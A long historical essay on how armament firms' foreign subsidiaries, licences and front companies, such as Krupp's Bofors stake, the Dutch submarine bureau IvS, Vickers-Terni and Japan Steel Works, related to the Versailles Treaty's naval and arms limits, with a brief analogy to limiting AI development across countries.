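# Armament Firms' Foreign Subsidiaries and Germany's Evasion of the Versailles Naval Limits

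## What the Treaty of Versailles forbade, and whom it bound

Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles, its peace treaty with the Allied and Associated Powers after the First World War, on 28 June 1919, and it came into force on 10 January 1920. Part V limited the army to 100,000 men and the navy to 15,000, took away Germany's submarines, and confined arms production to factories the Allies had approved. German industry and the Reichsmarine, the German navy of 1919 to 1935, preserved many of the forbidden skills abroad. Krupp, the country's main arms maker during the war, took a stake in the Swedish gunmaker Bofors, and German shipyards owned a submarine design bureau in the Netherlands, NV Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS), founded in 1922.

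It is hard to say whether such arrangements broke the treaty, because much of its text applied to German territory and the companies were based abroad. Limiting the development of artificial intelligence (AI) is difficult for a similar reason, since AI companies may have subsidiaries, laboratories and rented computing power in several countries.

### Four ways for a rule to reach a firm

A basis of jurisdiction is what brings a person or an act under a rule. Four matter for armament firms: place, nationality (for a company, where it is headquartered or registered), ownership, and use. The settlement with Germany contained an example of each.

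A ban on bringing arms into Germany applies to anyone at the German border, whether Swiss or German, but leaves dealers of both nationalities free to trade in Zurich. A duty to stop Germans from training foreign navies depends on nationality instead, so it covers a German officer even in Buenos Aires.

A protocol of January 1920 applied to equipment according to its ownership. Its terms appear in the US State Department's annotated text of the treaty, *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)*. German crews had scuttled their own interned fleet at Scapa Flow in Scotland, and the Allies demanded floating docks, cranes, tugs and dredgers in compensation. Germany had to list all such equipment in German ownership, wherever it lay, and specify which items its government had owned on the day of the armistice or had held "an important interest" in. Article 189 restricted use instead. Machinery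 and metal from broken-up warships could serve only "purely industrial or commercial purposes", so a salvaged engine could be used in a factory but not in a gunboat.

Companies can arrange their affairs to fall outside one link or another. A subsidiary is a company that another company controls, usually by owning more than half of its shares. If a German shipyard registers a subsidiary in the Netherlands, the new firm is Dutch in law, and a rule about German companies misses it, though a rule about German ownership does not. A minority stake is a shareholding below half. It may still bring influence, information or access, yet it escapes any ownership rule that starts at 50 per cent. (The 1920 protocol, with its "important interest", had a lower and vaguer threshold.)

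A licence agreement is a contract that lets one firm make another's designs, often with an exchange of technical results. It requires no shareholding, so only a rule on the transfer or use of designs can restrict it. A front company is one whose registered owners or stated business hide who directs it and why. An ownership rule formally applies to a front company, but it cannot be enforced until the real owner is identified.

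### What the articles covered

Six articles matter most for the later story. The US State Department text contains the three naval articles (181, 190 and 191), and Harvard Law School Library's *Part V of the Versailles Treaty* (1919) contains the other three.

| Article | Rule | How it binds |
|---|---|---|
| 181 | Germany may keep 6 battleships, 6 light cruisers, 12 destroyers and 12 torpedo boats in commission, and no submarines | The German state, wherever its ships are |
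| 190 | Germany may build or buy warships only as replacements, within limits of size and age | The German state, in any place |
| 191 | No building or acquiring of submarines in Germany | Place |
| 168 | Only works that the Allies approve may make arms; the rest must close, design offices included | Place, by implication |
| 170 | No arms imports into Germany, no arms exports, no manufacture for export | Act, tied to place |
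| 179 | No German military missions abroad; Germany must stop its nationals from serving in or instructing foreign forces | Nationality and act |

Article 190 forbade Germany to "construct or acquire any warships" except as replacements. The ban had no territorial limit, so a cruiser that the Reichsmarine ordered from a Spanish yard would have counted just like one built in Kiel. Replacements could displace at most 10,000 tons for an armoured ship, 6,000 for a light cruiser, 800 for a destroyer and 200 for a torpedo boat. Unless the old ship had sunk, Germany could not replace it until 20 years after its launch (15 for destroyers and torpedo boats). In June 1928 Germany laid down the first of its "pocket battleships". Its electrically welded hull and other weight savings left room, within the 10,000-ton limit, for armour and guns that gave it striking power comparable to a battleship's.

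Article 191, on submarines, had different wording. It forbade the "construction or acquisition of any submarine, even for commercial purposes", and ended with the words "in Germany". An earlier text, of 7 May 1919, had "construction and acquisition". The change to "or" presumably ruled out the argument that a yard building for a customer had acquired nothing. So the drafters thought about loopholes, including merchant submarines and yards that built to order, but they left the words "in Germany" in place.

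Article 168 restricted the firms most, requiring every unapproved establishment for the "manufacture, preparation, storage or design" of war material to close within three months. On its face, this included design offices. The article has no phrase like "in Germany", but it makes sense only there, since the Allies can hardly have meant to license every arms works in the world. In practice, they divided production by firm and by type of armament. American prosecutors described this division when they opened their case against Krupp's managers at Nuremberg, recorded in Harvard Law School Library's *Transcript for NMT 10* (1947). Krupp could make guns of more than 17 centimetres' calibre at Essen and no other armament. Rheinmetall, at Düsseldorf, could make the smaller guns, and other firms could make ammunition and the remaining weapons. The German government accepted these allocations on 15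 July 1921.

Article 192 repeated Article 170's export ban for naval weapons and stores, but added the words "in German territory" to the clause on manufacture.

In Article 179, besides the promise about missions, Germany agreed to take measures against nationals who left to enrol in a foreign force or give military instruction in any foreign country. The Allies promised in return not to employ Germans as military instructors, with an exception for the French Foreign Legion. Neutral governments made no such promise, and the rule was poorly observed. German officers often found work in military missions abroad, according to a note in the US State Department's *Chapter III.—Recruiting and military training (Art. 173 to 179)*, and by 1939 there were German missions in China, Argentina, Colombia and El Salvador.

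### A submarine built in Rotterdam

Did Article 191 forbid an arrangement in which a company registered in the Netherlands had a submarine built in Rotterdam for a foreign navy, from drawings by German engineers?

As worded, the submarine ban did not cover a boat built in Rotterdam for a foreign navy, because nobody was building or acquiring a submarine in Germany. Another naval clause strengthens this reading by showing that the drafters could extend a ban beyond Germany when they wanted to. Article 197 barred Germany for three months from building high-power wireless stations "in her own territory or that of Austria, Hungary, Bulgaria or Turkey".

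German naval men read the article the same way. Erich Raeder, a former head of the navy, told the International Military Tribunal in May 1946 that German designers' help with a Finnish submarine was "something which is not prohibited". According to Harvard Law School Library's *Transcript for IMT* (1946), his counsel objected that the meaning of Article 191 was a matter of legal argument, but the presiding judge allowed the questioning and said Raeder could give an opinion. In the French version of the proceedings at the Université de Caen, counsel asks Raeder whether the treaty banned only building and buying submarines, and Raeder answers yes, building "en Allemagne" (in Germany). A witness in an interrogation on the website PHDN recalled that the navy had always meant "to fulfill the word of the Versailles Treaty" and had developed its submarines in Holland through a civilian bureau.

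As a defendant, Raeder had every reason to read the treaty narrowly, but the prosecutors in the Krupp case were no more careful with its text. In the Harvard Law School Library transcript, they summarise Article 191 as forbidding Germany to construct or acquire any submarines. Their summary omits the words "in Germany" and so turns a ban on building or acquiring submarines within the country into a ban on the German state doing so anywhere.

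Other articles came closer to covering the Rotterdam submarine, and Article 190 offers the best case against it. If the Reichsmarine paid for the design bureau and directed its work, one can argue that Germany itself was constructing warships, and that building them abroad is no defence. That argument requires proof of who funded and controlled the company, which is hard to get because front companies are set up to hide it.

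Article 168 applied to design offices in Germany, whoever their clients were. A Kiel office that drew submarine hulls for a Dutch client was therefore an unapproved establishment for the design of war material, but the article did not cover the same engineers if they worked in the Netherlands. Raeder's defence of the help to Finland does not address this distinction.

Article 170 governed what crossed the German border. Submarine parts that a German works shipped to Rotterdam were exports of war material, and parts that came back for assembly were imports. The Berlin correspondent of the *Morning Post*, a London newspaper, took a laxer view in August 1926, in a report carried by the New Zealand Herald's *German Submarines* (1926). The correspondent held that the treaty did not stop German firms from supplying Russia with submarine parts, whether they worked in Germany or in neutral countries.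 The text supports this view for work in neutral countries but plainly not for work in Germany. It is less clear that Article 170 covered drawings, because it applies to "arms, munitions and war material of every kind" and does not mention designs, as Article 168 does.

Article 179 would have applied to a German officer who went abroad to train the submarine's foreign crew, but it is hard to apply to a civilian engineer who calculated the strength of the hull.

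### The control commissions

The Allies supervised German disarmament through three control commissions, one each for the army, the navy and the air force. Under Articles 203 to 210, set out with notes in the US State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*, the commissions could base themselves in Berlin and travel as often as they liked to "any point whatever in German territory". The German government had to appoint a representative to each commission, supply labour and documents, and pay the costs.

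The naval commission's officers entered the shipyards, supervised the scrapping of unfinished warships and took delivery of the submarines. They could demand the designs of warships and details of guns, torpedoes and mines. The military commission received the list of arms works and oversaw the destruction of surplus plant. Its representatives reached Krupp's works at Essen on 29 May 1920. Krupp's directors later counted roughly 10,000 machines, presses, furnaces, cranes and other installations destroyed under Allied supervision, along with more than 800,000 gauges, dies and special tools.

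None of this authority extended to Rotterdam or to the Bofors works in Sweden. It was also temporary. Article 203 placed under the commissions' control those clauses that had a time limit, such as the surrender of all submarines within one month. The ban on building new ones had no time limit, and it outlasted the inspectors:

- The air commission stopped work in March 1922, though a smaller committee stayed until August 1926.
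- The naval commission dissolved on 30 September 1924.
- The military commission withdrew on 31 January 1927, under a protocol that Germany and five other governments had agreed in Geneva the month before.

Allied naval inspectors therefore remained in Germany for only about the first two years of IvS's existence. The naval commission was also small, costing 3.8 million gold marks over its life, compared with 21.8 million for the military commission.

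The remaining provision was Article 213, which required Germany to assist any investigation that the Council of the League of Nations ordered by majority vote. The US State Department's *Section V.—General articles (Art. 211 to 213)* reports that the Council drew up a procedure in September 1924, with teams of at least three experts of different nationalities, and gave them rights of entry and search the following March. In June 1925 the Council wrote to Germany and the other defeated states expecting their cooperation, but it never received the assent it wanted. Article 213 became applicable to Germany on the day the military commission left, but the Council never used it there.

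The only case under these rules concerned Hungary. In January 1928, Austrian customs officers at the Hungarian border seized five wagonloads of machine-gun parts from Italy, which the sender had declared as "machine parts". The Council could not establish where the parts were going.

### German law and the neutral states

The treaty had more than the force of ordinary law inside Germany. Article 211 gave the government three months to bring German legislation into line with it. The US State Department's *Chapter I.—Effectives and cadres of the German Army (Art. 159 to 163)* mentions a statute of 21 August 1920 that fixed the army and navy at their treaty strengths.

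In January 1927 the legal division of the German Defence Ministry wrote that the treaty was "also a law of the Reich" and bound all members of the Reich at home. It ranked even above the constitution, the lawyers reasoned, because Article 178 left the treaty's provisions unaffected. Members of the government who took part in preparing to mobilise a larger force than the treaty allowed could face indictment before the state court. A memorandum from the ministry's armaments office reached the same conclusion a few weeks later. Both documents come from the prosecutors' opening in the Krupp case, and the prosecutors picked what helped them. Still, officials of a ministry that was itself evading the treaty had little to gain from writing this down.

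Six months after the military inspectors left, the Reichstag, the German parliament, passed a War Material Law dated 27 July 1927. An index entry in the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Kriegsgerät* records that it had the majority needed to amend the constitution. The opening sections, in *Gesetz über Kriegsgerät* (1929), ban importing or exporting war material and making it for export. They also ban making, storing or trading it for use at home, with some exceptions. A list of covered products follows, including mortars, machine guns and rifles. These rules again apply to German territory and its borders. A Krupp engineer who sent a gun barrel out of Essen risked breaking German law, but nothing in those opening sections covered the same engineer's work in Sweden.

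The treaty also imposed no duties on the countries where such engineers worked. The preamble of the *Treaty of Versailles* lists its parties as the Allied and Associated Powers on one side and Germany on the other. The Netherlands and Sweden, which had stayed neutral in the war, were not parties, and a treaty does not bind a state that has not accepted it. The Dutch government therefore had no obligation under Versailles to close a submarine design bureau or ask who owned it, and the Swedish government had none to examine the share register of Bofors. Allied governments that objected could press Berlin or ask The Hague and Stockholm to act under their own laws.

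## Armament firms with factories and shareholdings abroad before and after 1914

Arms companies owned factories and shares abroad long before the Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's navy. By 1914 the two largest British armament firms, Armstrong and Vickers, owned all or part of gun factories in Italy and Japan. A German company had made torpedoes in Venice, and firms in five countries had pooled patents for armour plate. Nearly all of this was lawful, and the countries where the foreign firms' factories stood had generally encouraged it.

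British law barely restricted arms exports before 1914. The Exportation of Arms Act 1900 let the government prohibit exports that an enemy might use against British forces, but according to *Battleships and Dividends* (Marchisio 2012), a comparative history of British and Italian naval arms makers, no government seems to have used this power before 1914. Ministers expected wars to be short and decided by the ships already afloat, so selling a battleship to a foreign navy did little harm as long as the Royal Navy kept its large lead in numbers. Exports also kept gun factories and shipyards busy between British orders. Since no firm held a technical lead for long, governments gained more than they lost by letting companies trade patents.

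France controlled its arms firms' dealings abroad more tightly than Britain did. According to Segreto's *La industria de armamento y el desarrollo económico italiano (1861-1939)* (1993), the French government blocked an agreement between the French gunmaker Schneider and the Italian steel company Terni in 1901–02, then authorised one between Schneider and Terni's rival Ansaldo in 1910. A government that wanted to control such dealings could therefore do so, but Britain chose not to.

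### Why navies wanted guns made at home

Until the mid-nineteenth century, a naval gun could serve for decades, and state arsenals met most peacetime needs. From about 1860, guns and warships went out of date within a few years, and countries without modern works had to buy from those that had them. Italy became one of Armstrong's most loyal customers. Japan ordered battleships from Armstrong that its own yards could not build, including the *Hatsuse*, launched on the Tyne in 1899.

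Buying abroad gave a navy good ships quickly but left it dependent on foreign factories for later ones. In the 1880s Italian ministers decided that this dependence was dangerous, especially for steel. They backed the founding of the Terni steelworks in 1884 and had to rescue it from bankruptcy twice within ten years. They also wanted a domestic industry for its own sake, and in 1887 they raised tariffs to protect Italian manufacturers.

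Italy had one strong lever over foreign suppliers, which was its own orders. The government told Schwartzkopff, a German torpedo maker, that it would get a large contract only if it opened a branch in Italy, and the firm set up its works in Venice. In late 1884 the government began talks with Armstrong, which opened a gun factory at Pozzuoli, near Naples, in 1889. The policy worked, at least by its own measure. Between 1905 and 1913 the Italian navy paid more than 140 million lire for guns, torpedoes and other weapons, by Segreto's figures, and only 2.2 million of that went to firms abroad. (Armstrong's factory at Pozzuoli counted as a firm in Italy.)

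According to the company history of the steelmaker Kobelco, Japan's navy also set out to develop private factories after the war with Russia in 1904–05, and its arsenals gave them technical guidance as well as orders.

A supplier could set up a local company to keep a customer who would otherwise stop buying, but a local factory could still be treated as foreign. Armstrong had a factory at Pozzuoli, in Italy, and its directors admitted in 1900, in minutes that Marchisio quotes, that the works had stood still for about eight years. Pozzuoli made guns but neither steel nor ammunition. It bought its steel from Terni, and the directors expected that if Terni cut them off, the government would not let them import their own from England. Italians who opposed giving Pozzuoli orders always pointed out that it was a foreign firm.

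In 1903 Armstrong tried to solve this by taking a half share in a new company that bought Ansaldo, in partnership with the Italian businessman Ferdinando Maria Perrone. Armstrong wanted a steady outlet for Pozzuoli's guns, while Perrone hoped for British technology and foreign orders, and by 1908 the partnership had effectively ended. Pozzuoli benefited more from having its own steelworks. Its workforce grew from under 1,500 in 1904 to about 3,700 in 1911, when Armstrong valued the plant at around £1 million.

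Krupp did not invest in Italy, although the German government asked it to in 1908 and again in 1912. The firm preferred to export from Essen and did not want to share its technology with a partner.

### Vickers-Terni

By 1905 Terni made armour plate and had acquired two shipbuilding businesses, Odero and Orlando. It lacked only guns to build a complete warship. After the failed approach to Schneider, it offered to buy half of Armstrong's Pozzuoli works, but the two firms could not agree on who would run them. Vickers then accepted a junior position in a company with an Italian majority, which Armstrong had refused.

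The new firm, Vickers-Terni, started with capital of 2.5 million lire, or about £100,000. Marchisio, working from Terni's records, puts the Vickers share at 22.5 per cent, while Segreto gives 30 per cent. Terni, the shipyards and two of their owners subscribed the rest. Albert Vickers became chairman, though Italians held most of the board seats.

Vickers contributed little money: on the lower figure, its initial holding cost about £22,500. Terni wanted its knowledge, and Vickers supplied drawings, patents and training in Britain for technicians and engineers. In return it received a royalty of 10 per cent of the annual profits, on top of its dividends, and could veto any sale of the factory's products abroad. Terni contributed cheap gun forgings and, just as important, its contacts in the Italian navy.

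The partners took seven years to turn the drawings into guns. Bureaucratic trouble delayed construction at La Spezia, the naval port they had chosen, until 1908. In 1910 the navy ordered thirteen 305-millimetre guns for the battleship *Andrea Doria*, but the plant was not ready and Vickers made them in Britain. Marchisio reasonably doubts that Vickers was in a hurry to finish the Italian works. The plant completed its first guns in 1912. Good mechanics were hard to find, and the company took many from Orlando's yard at Leghorn. By 1914 its capital had reached 15 million lire, most of it from the Italian shareholders.

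Even then the factory depended on foreign designs. In 1912 a group of Italian firms led by Vickers-Terni won an army contract for field guns designed by a French officer, Colonel Déport. Deliveries began only in 1914.

Vickers earned rather little in Italy. Segreto calculates that its work for the Italian government, mostly subcontracted from Vickers-Terni, made up 2.09 per cent of its foreign receipts between 1903 and 1916. He blames the firm for investing too little capital, taking part in management only formally and barely supervising the companies it had helped to set up.

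After the war the Italians needed Vickers less, and Vickers was short of cash. Terni absorbed Vickers-Terni, which reduced the British holding to a much smaller share of a larger company. A revised agreement extended technical help to 1930 but replaced the 10 per cent of profits with a royalty of 1 or 2 per cent on contracts. Terni increasingly ignored the agreement, and the two firms sometimes bid against each other for foreign orders. Vickers withdrew in 1934, by which time the Italian state controlled Terni.

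Armstrong lost £625,767 in the first eleven months of 1926, according to the Science Museum Group's *Sir W G Armstrong Whitworth & Co Ltd*, and the next year it merged its arms business with that of Vickers to form Vickers-Armstrongs, two-thirds owned by Vickers. Armstrong's subsidiary at Pozzuoli went into liquidation at the same time. The Italian government seized its land, buildings and machinery in 1928 and leased the works to Ansaldo.

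### Japan Steel Works

The Japanese venture began with the Hokkaido Colliery and Railway Company, a coal company on Japan's northern island. In 1906 the state nationalised its railways, and the directors decided to go into iron. They asked Vice-Admiral Yamanouchi Masuji, commander of the Kure naval station, to look at the plans. *日露戦後北海道炭礦汽船株式会社の経営危機* (Miyashita 宮下, 1994), a study of the company's finances, describes how he advised them to make steel instead. The plan became a joint company for steel and weapons with Armstrong and Vickers.

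The partners signed their contract in London in July 1907 and founded Japan Steel Works in Tokyo that November, with a capital of 10 million yen. Hokkaido Colliery took half of the shares, and Armstrong and Vickers took a quarter each. The British firms procured the machinery and materials, while Hokkaido Colliery prepared the site at the port of Muroran and managed construction. Yamanouchi became the new firm's adviser without leaving the navy, and several naval engineers joined on the same terms.

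All of this was public knowledge. In March 1909 a New Zealand newspaper carried a London report, Otago Witness' *Guns for Japan* (1909), that the two British firms had almost finished a gun-forging works in Japan, which the Japanese admiralty would manage with the help of English experts. The report added that the Japanese government intended to buy the works, but the shares stayed with the companies.

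Part of the plant started up in May 1909 and all of it was running by January 1911. The venture nearly ruined the Japanese partner, Hokkaido Colliery, which had put 7.5 million yen into it by 1910, about a fifth of its assets, while the coal market was weak. Hokkaido Colliery could not repay its loans from the Mitsui bank, the directors resigned together, and the Mitsui group took charge of its reconstruction. Japan Steel Works lost 105,000 yen in 1911 and 336,000 in 1912 before it made a profit. It depended mainly on the navy, which by Miyashita's figures placed about 84 per cent of its orders, by value, between 1909 and 1914.

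The navy gained a domestic source for the barrel, the hardest part of a big gun to make, which starts as a very large steel forging. Asia Sentinel's *One Steel Mill Holds Key to the Nuclear Revival* (2008) describes making naval gun barrels as the company's main purpose and reports that Muroran forged the 18-inch guns of the *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever built. Japan took longer to become independent in design. While Muroran was coming into operation, the navy ordered the battlecruiser *Kongō* from Vickers so that its engineers could learn the latest methods. Imports of complete warships then fell sharply.

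Nagura (奈倉), in *戦後における日本製鋼所・英国側株主の在日財産回復問題*, found from the Vickers archive that the British owners tried repeatedly to sell their shares from the early 1920s. They reached a deal with Mitsui in the mid-1930s, but it fell through, and they sold only their allotments of new shares, in 1937 and 1940. When war broke out in December 1941, Vickers-Armstrongs still owned 70,490 shares in a company that made guns for the Japanese navy. Japan put the shares under a custodian as enemy property, and by the end of 1942 the custodian had sold them to Mitsui's trading company.

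After the Second World War, Vickers-Armstrongs recovered about 10.8 million yen for its Japanese assets. It could also have reclaimed the shares by returning the sale money and paying for later share issues, but it considered this too risky and gave up the right in December 1952. The original shares had cost £127,032, and the company had long since written them down to nothing.

### Pools and licences

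Arms firms could also share technology without owning a factory together. *Brothers in Arms?*, from the campaigning history website Arming All Sides, describes how the Harvey United Steel Company brought together the main armour makers of Britain, Germany, France, Italy and the United States from 1901 to 1913. Members used common patents, and Krupp collected royalties on the armour they made.

The pool spread a manufacturing method but also restricted trade. It apparently reserved the Italian market for Terni, and one reason Armstrong's directors gave for buying into Ansaldo was that they might then be able to supply Ansaldo with plate from their works in Manchester. From 1902 Vickers and Armstrong exchanged designs for British work without charging royalties, and in 1913 they agreed to share foreign business equally, although Segreto notes that they never reached a general agreement for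 Italy.

*Vickers and Krupp*, on the Arming All Sides website, describes a 1902 licence agreement that gave Vickers the right to make two of Krupp's fuzes, the devices that set off a shell. Vickers had to pay royalties for 15 years and tell Krupp of any improvement in design or manufacture. The duty to share improvements mattered more than the royalties, because it obliged a British firm to help its German competitor make better fuzes.

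Vickers stopped paying Krupp royalties during the war but kept using its fuze design. It sold the British government an estimated 14 million fuzes of one of the two types and continued to include the royalty in its prices, though it had stopped setting the money aside for Krupp. The government later recovered the overpayment. Krupp claimed more than £300,000 before an Anglo-German tribunal for the period up to September 1917 and settled for £40,000 in September 1926. At the same time, Vickers was buying the British rights to a clock fuze and other Krupp patents.

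There is little evidence for the conclusion in *Arming All Sides* that Vickers helped to fund German rearmament through its royalties. The sum was small, it settled a debt for wartime production, and there is no record of what Krupp spent it on. The sale of the clock fuze is more interesting, because it gave Krupp income from a weapon design when the treaty barred it from making fuzes. The sale was probably lawful, since the export ban did not mention designs, but any design work on the fuze at Essen after the treaty came into force was probably illegal.

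### Did the foreign holdings weaken national restrictions?

An export rule that stops guns from leaving British ports has no effect on a gun made at La Spezia from British drawings. The British government also had no way to take back what Italian engineers had learned in Britain once they had finished their training and gone home.

Before 1914 this problem was mostly theoretical, since Britain had hardly any restrictions to weaken. It became practical in March 1921, when Britain introduced permanent licensing of arms exports. According to historian Jonathan Grant's *Between Depression and Disarmament*, a study of the interwar arms trade with Eastern Europe, a general licence covered most destinations but excluded Germany, Austria, Hungary, Bulgaria, Russia, China and colonial Africa.

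The torpedo maker Whitehead shows how a sale could escape British control. The British firms Vickers, Armstrong and John Brown had jointly controlled Whitehead from 1906, and it opened a factory in Naples in 1914. The Orlando group took over the Italian business in 1924, and in 1932 the Soviet navy placed a large order with it. A British factory would have needed special permission to supply Russia, but the Italian one did not. A rule based on ownership would not have covered the order either, because the British owners had sold out.

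There is plenty of evidence that the ability to make arms spread to other countries. Italy bought its heavy guns from Britain in the 1870s, but ranked among the world's five largest arms exporters every year from 1926 to 1932. Evasion is a narrower charge, because it requires someone bound by a limit to use a foreign company to get round it. The Soviet torpedo order does not qualify, since the seller was an Italian company under no duty to Britain. Britain might not have refused the order anyway, as it granted an average of more than 400 licences a year from 1931 to 1937 and turned down only 27 applications in total.

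No evidence ties Vickers-Terni or Japan Steel Works to evasion of a limit. Versailles restricted Germany, while Italy and Japan were on the winning side, and neither company is known to have worked for German clients or to have made weapons that its British shareholders could not lawfully export. Segreto follows Vickers-Terni until the British withdrawal and mentions the treaty only in connection with Ansaldo and Krupp. Ansaldo turned to Krupp for gun technology between the wars for technical reasons, and Krupp agreed eagerly because it saw a way around the treaty's restrictions. Krupp's sale of submarine plans to Japan was also a separate transaction.

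The Washington Treaty of 1922 also limited Japan's navy, but it expired at the end of 1936. The *Yamato* was laid down the following year, so its 18-inch guns broke no agreement in force. Japan's ability to make such guns had outlasted the British partnership that helped to create it. By then the British shareholders had been trying to leave Muroran for more than a decade.

Foreign holdings could in principle have strengthened restrictions. Vickers had a contractual veto over exports from La Spezia, and the British government could have asked the firm to use it to keep Italian guns out of a particular country. Segreto finds no sign that the government intervened in the venture at any stage.

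### The "merchants of death"

Many people between the wars took a much darker view of these firms. In 1921 a League of Nations commission listed complaints against arms companies, including that they had caused wars, formed rings to exploit their own governments and bribed officials abroad. Public anger faded in the hopeful mid-1920s and returned after Germany left the Disarmament Conference in 1933. Fenner Brockway published *The Bloody Traffic* that year, and in 1934 *Merchants of Death*, by H. C. Engelbrecht and F. C. Hanighen, gave the argument its name. Such books helped bring about public inquiries in the United States and Britain.

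Some of the critics' claims were sound. The Harvey pool was a ring by any ordinary definition, and Vickers charged the British government for royalties that the firm was not paying. Basil Zaharoff, the firm's most notorious salesman, wrote in October 1918 that the new states of Eastern Europe would arm themselves regardless of what the great powers said, and that Vickers should be ready to arrange their first loans.

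Business historians object mainly to the critics' evidence. Clive Trebilcock argued in 1970 that the critics had focused on the arms traffic and neglected the industry behind it, and that bribery had more to do with particular countries than with armaments as a product. Grant, who worked in the archives of Vickers, Schneider and the Czech firm Škoda, sets out to disprove the "myth", but he accepts that the charges of bribery and corruption may be broadly right. He finds that the details are often wrong or missing. For example, Engelbrecht accused Schneider and Škoda of selling Hitler hundreds of tanks, a charge nobody has substantiated.

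Joanna Spear's history of Armstrong and Vickers, *The Business of Armaments*, describes firms that began largely independent of the British state and had become interdependent with it by 1955. According to Phillips's (2023) *Review of The Business of Armaments*, they mostly received very little government help in foreign markets. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the companies steered British policy, though Phillips thinks Spear could have said more about the officers who moved between the forces and the firms. General Sir Noel Birch left his post as Master General of the Ordnance in 1927 and immediately joined the board of Vickers-Armstrongs.

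The Italian and Japanese ventures mostly support the business historians. Terni sought out Vickers, a Japanese admiral proposed the steelworks at Muroran, and in both countries the British firms gained less influence than they had expected. The critics also tended to assume that whoever owned a company ran it. Schneider bought a majority of Škoda in 1919, and later writers treated the Czech firm as an arm of Schneider and even of the French government. Grant disputes this, arguing that a large shareholding may give only the illusion of control and that a small one can bring real power. A rule that applied only to shareholdings above 50 per cent would have covered Schneider's stake in Škoda but missed the export veto that Vickers held at La Spezia.

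## Krupp's decision to stay in armaments and its stake in Bofors, 1919–1935

In October 1918 Krupp employed 168,000 people, about twice as many as before the war, and many of them made weapons that the Treaty of Versailles would soon forbid. The directors put the firm's losses at 10,000 machines and installations. The historian Epkenhans gives a narrower count from the company archive in *Grundprobleme des Verhältnisses von Staat, Militär und Rüstungsindustrie in Deutschland, 1871–1933*. Between 1920 and 1925 the artillery and ammunition workshops lost 9,173 machines, worth 102 million marks, or 44.5 per cent of the machines there. Germany's small forces had little use for the heavy guns that Krupp could still make.

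In the months after the armistice, Krupp repaired 238 guns and finished 315 new ones. The prosecutors at Nuremberg presented this as an early sign of the firm's intentions. Epkenhans instead describes it as emergency work to avoid mass dismissals, and notes that the local workers' and soldiers' council supported it and that Krupp had to hand the guns over to the Allies.

### The decision to keep the designers

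Krupp's directors explained the firm's decision in a report for 1937–38, which prosecutors read out at the trial recorded by Harvard Law School Library. Krupp had kept its workforce together on peacetime products, against the advice of outside experts, so that the workshops would be ready if arms orders returned. The alternative was to give up war material for good, live off its coal mines and steelworks, and dismiss everyone it no longer needed. The directors chose products that would give the staff practice in working and refining metal, even when they sold at a loss. Krupp made locomotives, cash registers, padlocks and milk cans, and covered the losses with earnings from its mines and steelworks, its reserves and the dividends it withheld.

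Gustav Krupp von Bohlen und Halbach, who ran the firm for its owner, his wife Bertha, later wrote that the Allies had destroyed the machines and tools but the men remained. He was proud that the firm's milk cans had "duped" the Allied inspectors. But such civilian goods were legal, since the Versailles Treaty did not prevent former gun designers in Essen from designing products like cash registers.

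Krupp could have survived without weapons, since it had never been purely an arms company. In 1914 its arms workshops employed about a fifth of its workers and brought in just under 40 per cent of its turnover. In the 1920s war material made up barely more than 1 per cent. Its successor, thyssenkrupp, says the new product lines took many years to succeed.

It is unclear when Krupp decided to stay in armaments. Gustav Krupp dated the decision to 1919, and the prosecutors dated it to 1920. Epkenhans finds that the surviving files do not show how the management reached it. He doubts that the firm ever seriously considered leaving armaments altogether, given its traditional ties to the military and its business interests. He also finds that cooperation with the army only really began in the summer of 1921, when the army approached Krupp with the support of the chancellor, Joseph Wirth.

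Krupp's financial decisions suggest that its managers cared about more than preserving German arms skills. In 1920 the firm turned down both a plan to sell some of its shares in the United States and a close partnership with its French rival Schneider. According to one Krupp director, Schneider wanted the partnership as a guarantee that Krupp would stay out of military work. By 1925, however, Krupp was so short of money that its directors proposed selling half the shares in England. The government and the army did not want to lose their most experienced supplier, and the state lent the firm 40 million marks.

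### The secret agreement and the Berlin office

On 13 July 1921, two days before the German government accepted the Allied division of gun-making between Krupp and Rheinmetall, Krupp reached an agreement with Rheinmetall's two other large shareholders, the electrical company AEG and the firm Otto Wolff. A secret clause gave Krupp direct control of Rheinmetall's arms production through the company's supervisory bodies. Epkenhans could not establish whether Krupp ever used this power. If it did, the two firms' arms work was much less separate than it appeared, and inspectors checking the machinery in Düsseldorf would not have noticed.

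Krupp and the Defence Ministry reached a secret agreement on 25 January 1922. For political reasons they made it a gentlemen's agreement rather than an official contract. The ministry wanted Krupp's help with guns of 17 centimetres and below, ammunition and vehicles, all of which the Allies had barred the firm from making. Krupp would provide drawings and technical assistance, and the ministry would share what it learned from its own work. Krupp's artillery department later described the agreement as their first joint step to circumvent the treaty.

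The department had formally closed in 1919, but Krupp had kept many of its staff on other work. After the agreement, these staff began to work systematically with army artillery officers. French troops occupied the Ruhr, including Essen, in 1923, and Krupp moved the design work to Spandau, near Berlin.

On 1 July 1925 Krupp and the army's weapons inspectorate set up an artillery design office in Berlin under the name Koch und Kienzle. This front company handled at least half a dozen important gun projects. It was much easier to hide than a gun factory, because designers need little more than desks and paper. It almost certainly broke the treaty's rule on design offices.

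The Allied inspectors signed their final report on Krupp on 16 March 1926 and left Essen, about ten months before the military control commission withdrew from Germany. Krupp then rebuilt its artillery design department at Essen and closed Koch und Kienzle at the end of 1927. The number of engineers and technicians in Krupp's design departments rose from 10 in 1926 to 153 in 1932. They worked on self-propelled guns, tank guns, barrels, breech blocks and gun carriages. Rheinmetall built the guns and tank prototypes they designed, and the army tested them in the Soviet Union. Krupp itself began making forbidden weapons in growing numbers only in 1932–33.

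Most of Krupp's forbidden design work therefore seems to have taken place inside Germany after the inspectors left. The foreign arrangement mattered most before then, when work at home was riskier and the design staff was very small.

### How far to trust Krupp's accounts

Krupp's managers wrote most of the surviving accounts between 1937 and 1943, when German firms could boast of having defied Versailles. They also had money at stake. In July 1940 Krupp sent the High Command of the Armed Forces a memorandum asking for higher prices. The firm claimed to have maintained its arms staff and workshops from 1918 to 1933 "without government orders" and at its own expense, and put its material losses at several hundred million marks.

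Other evidence contradicts Krupp's claim about costs. The state rescued the firm with a loan in 1925, and Epkenhans found that the army paid the engineers who designed the forbidden guns. In a letter to Gustav Krupp, Wirth recalled that as chancellor and finance minister he had released considerable state funds to preserve German arms technology, which assured the firm of ten years' work for the government. (The trial transcript dates this letter to 1920, which must be wrong, because Wirth mentions events up to 1923.) Krupp made its claim while asking for higher prices, so it had an obvious reason to leave out public money.

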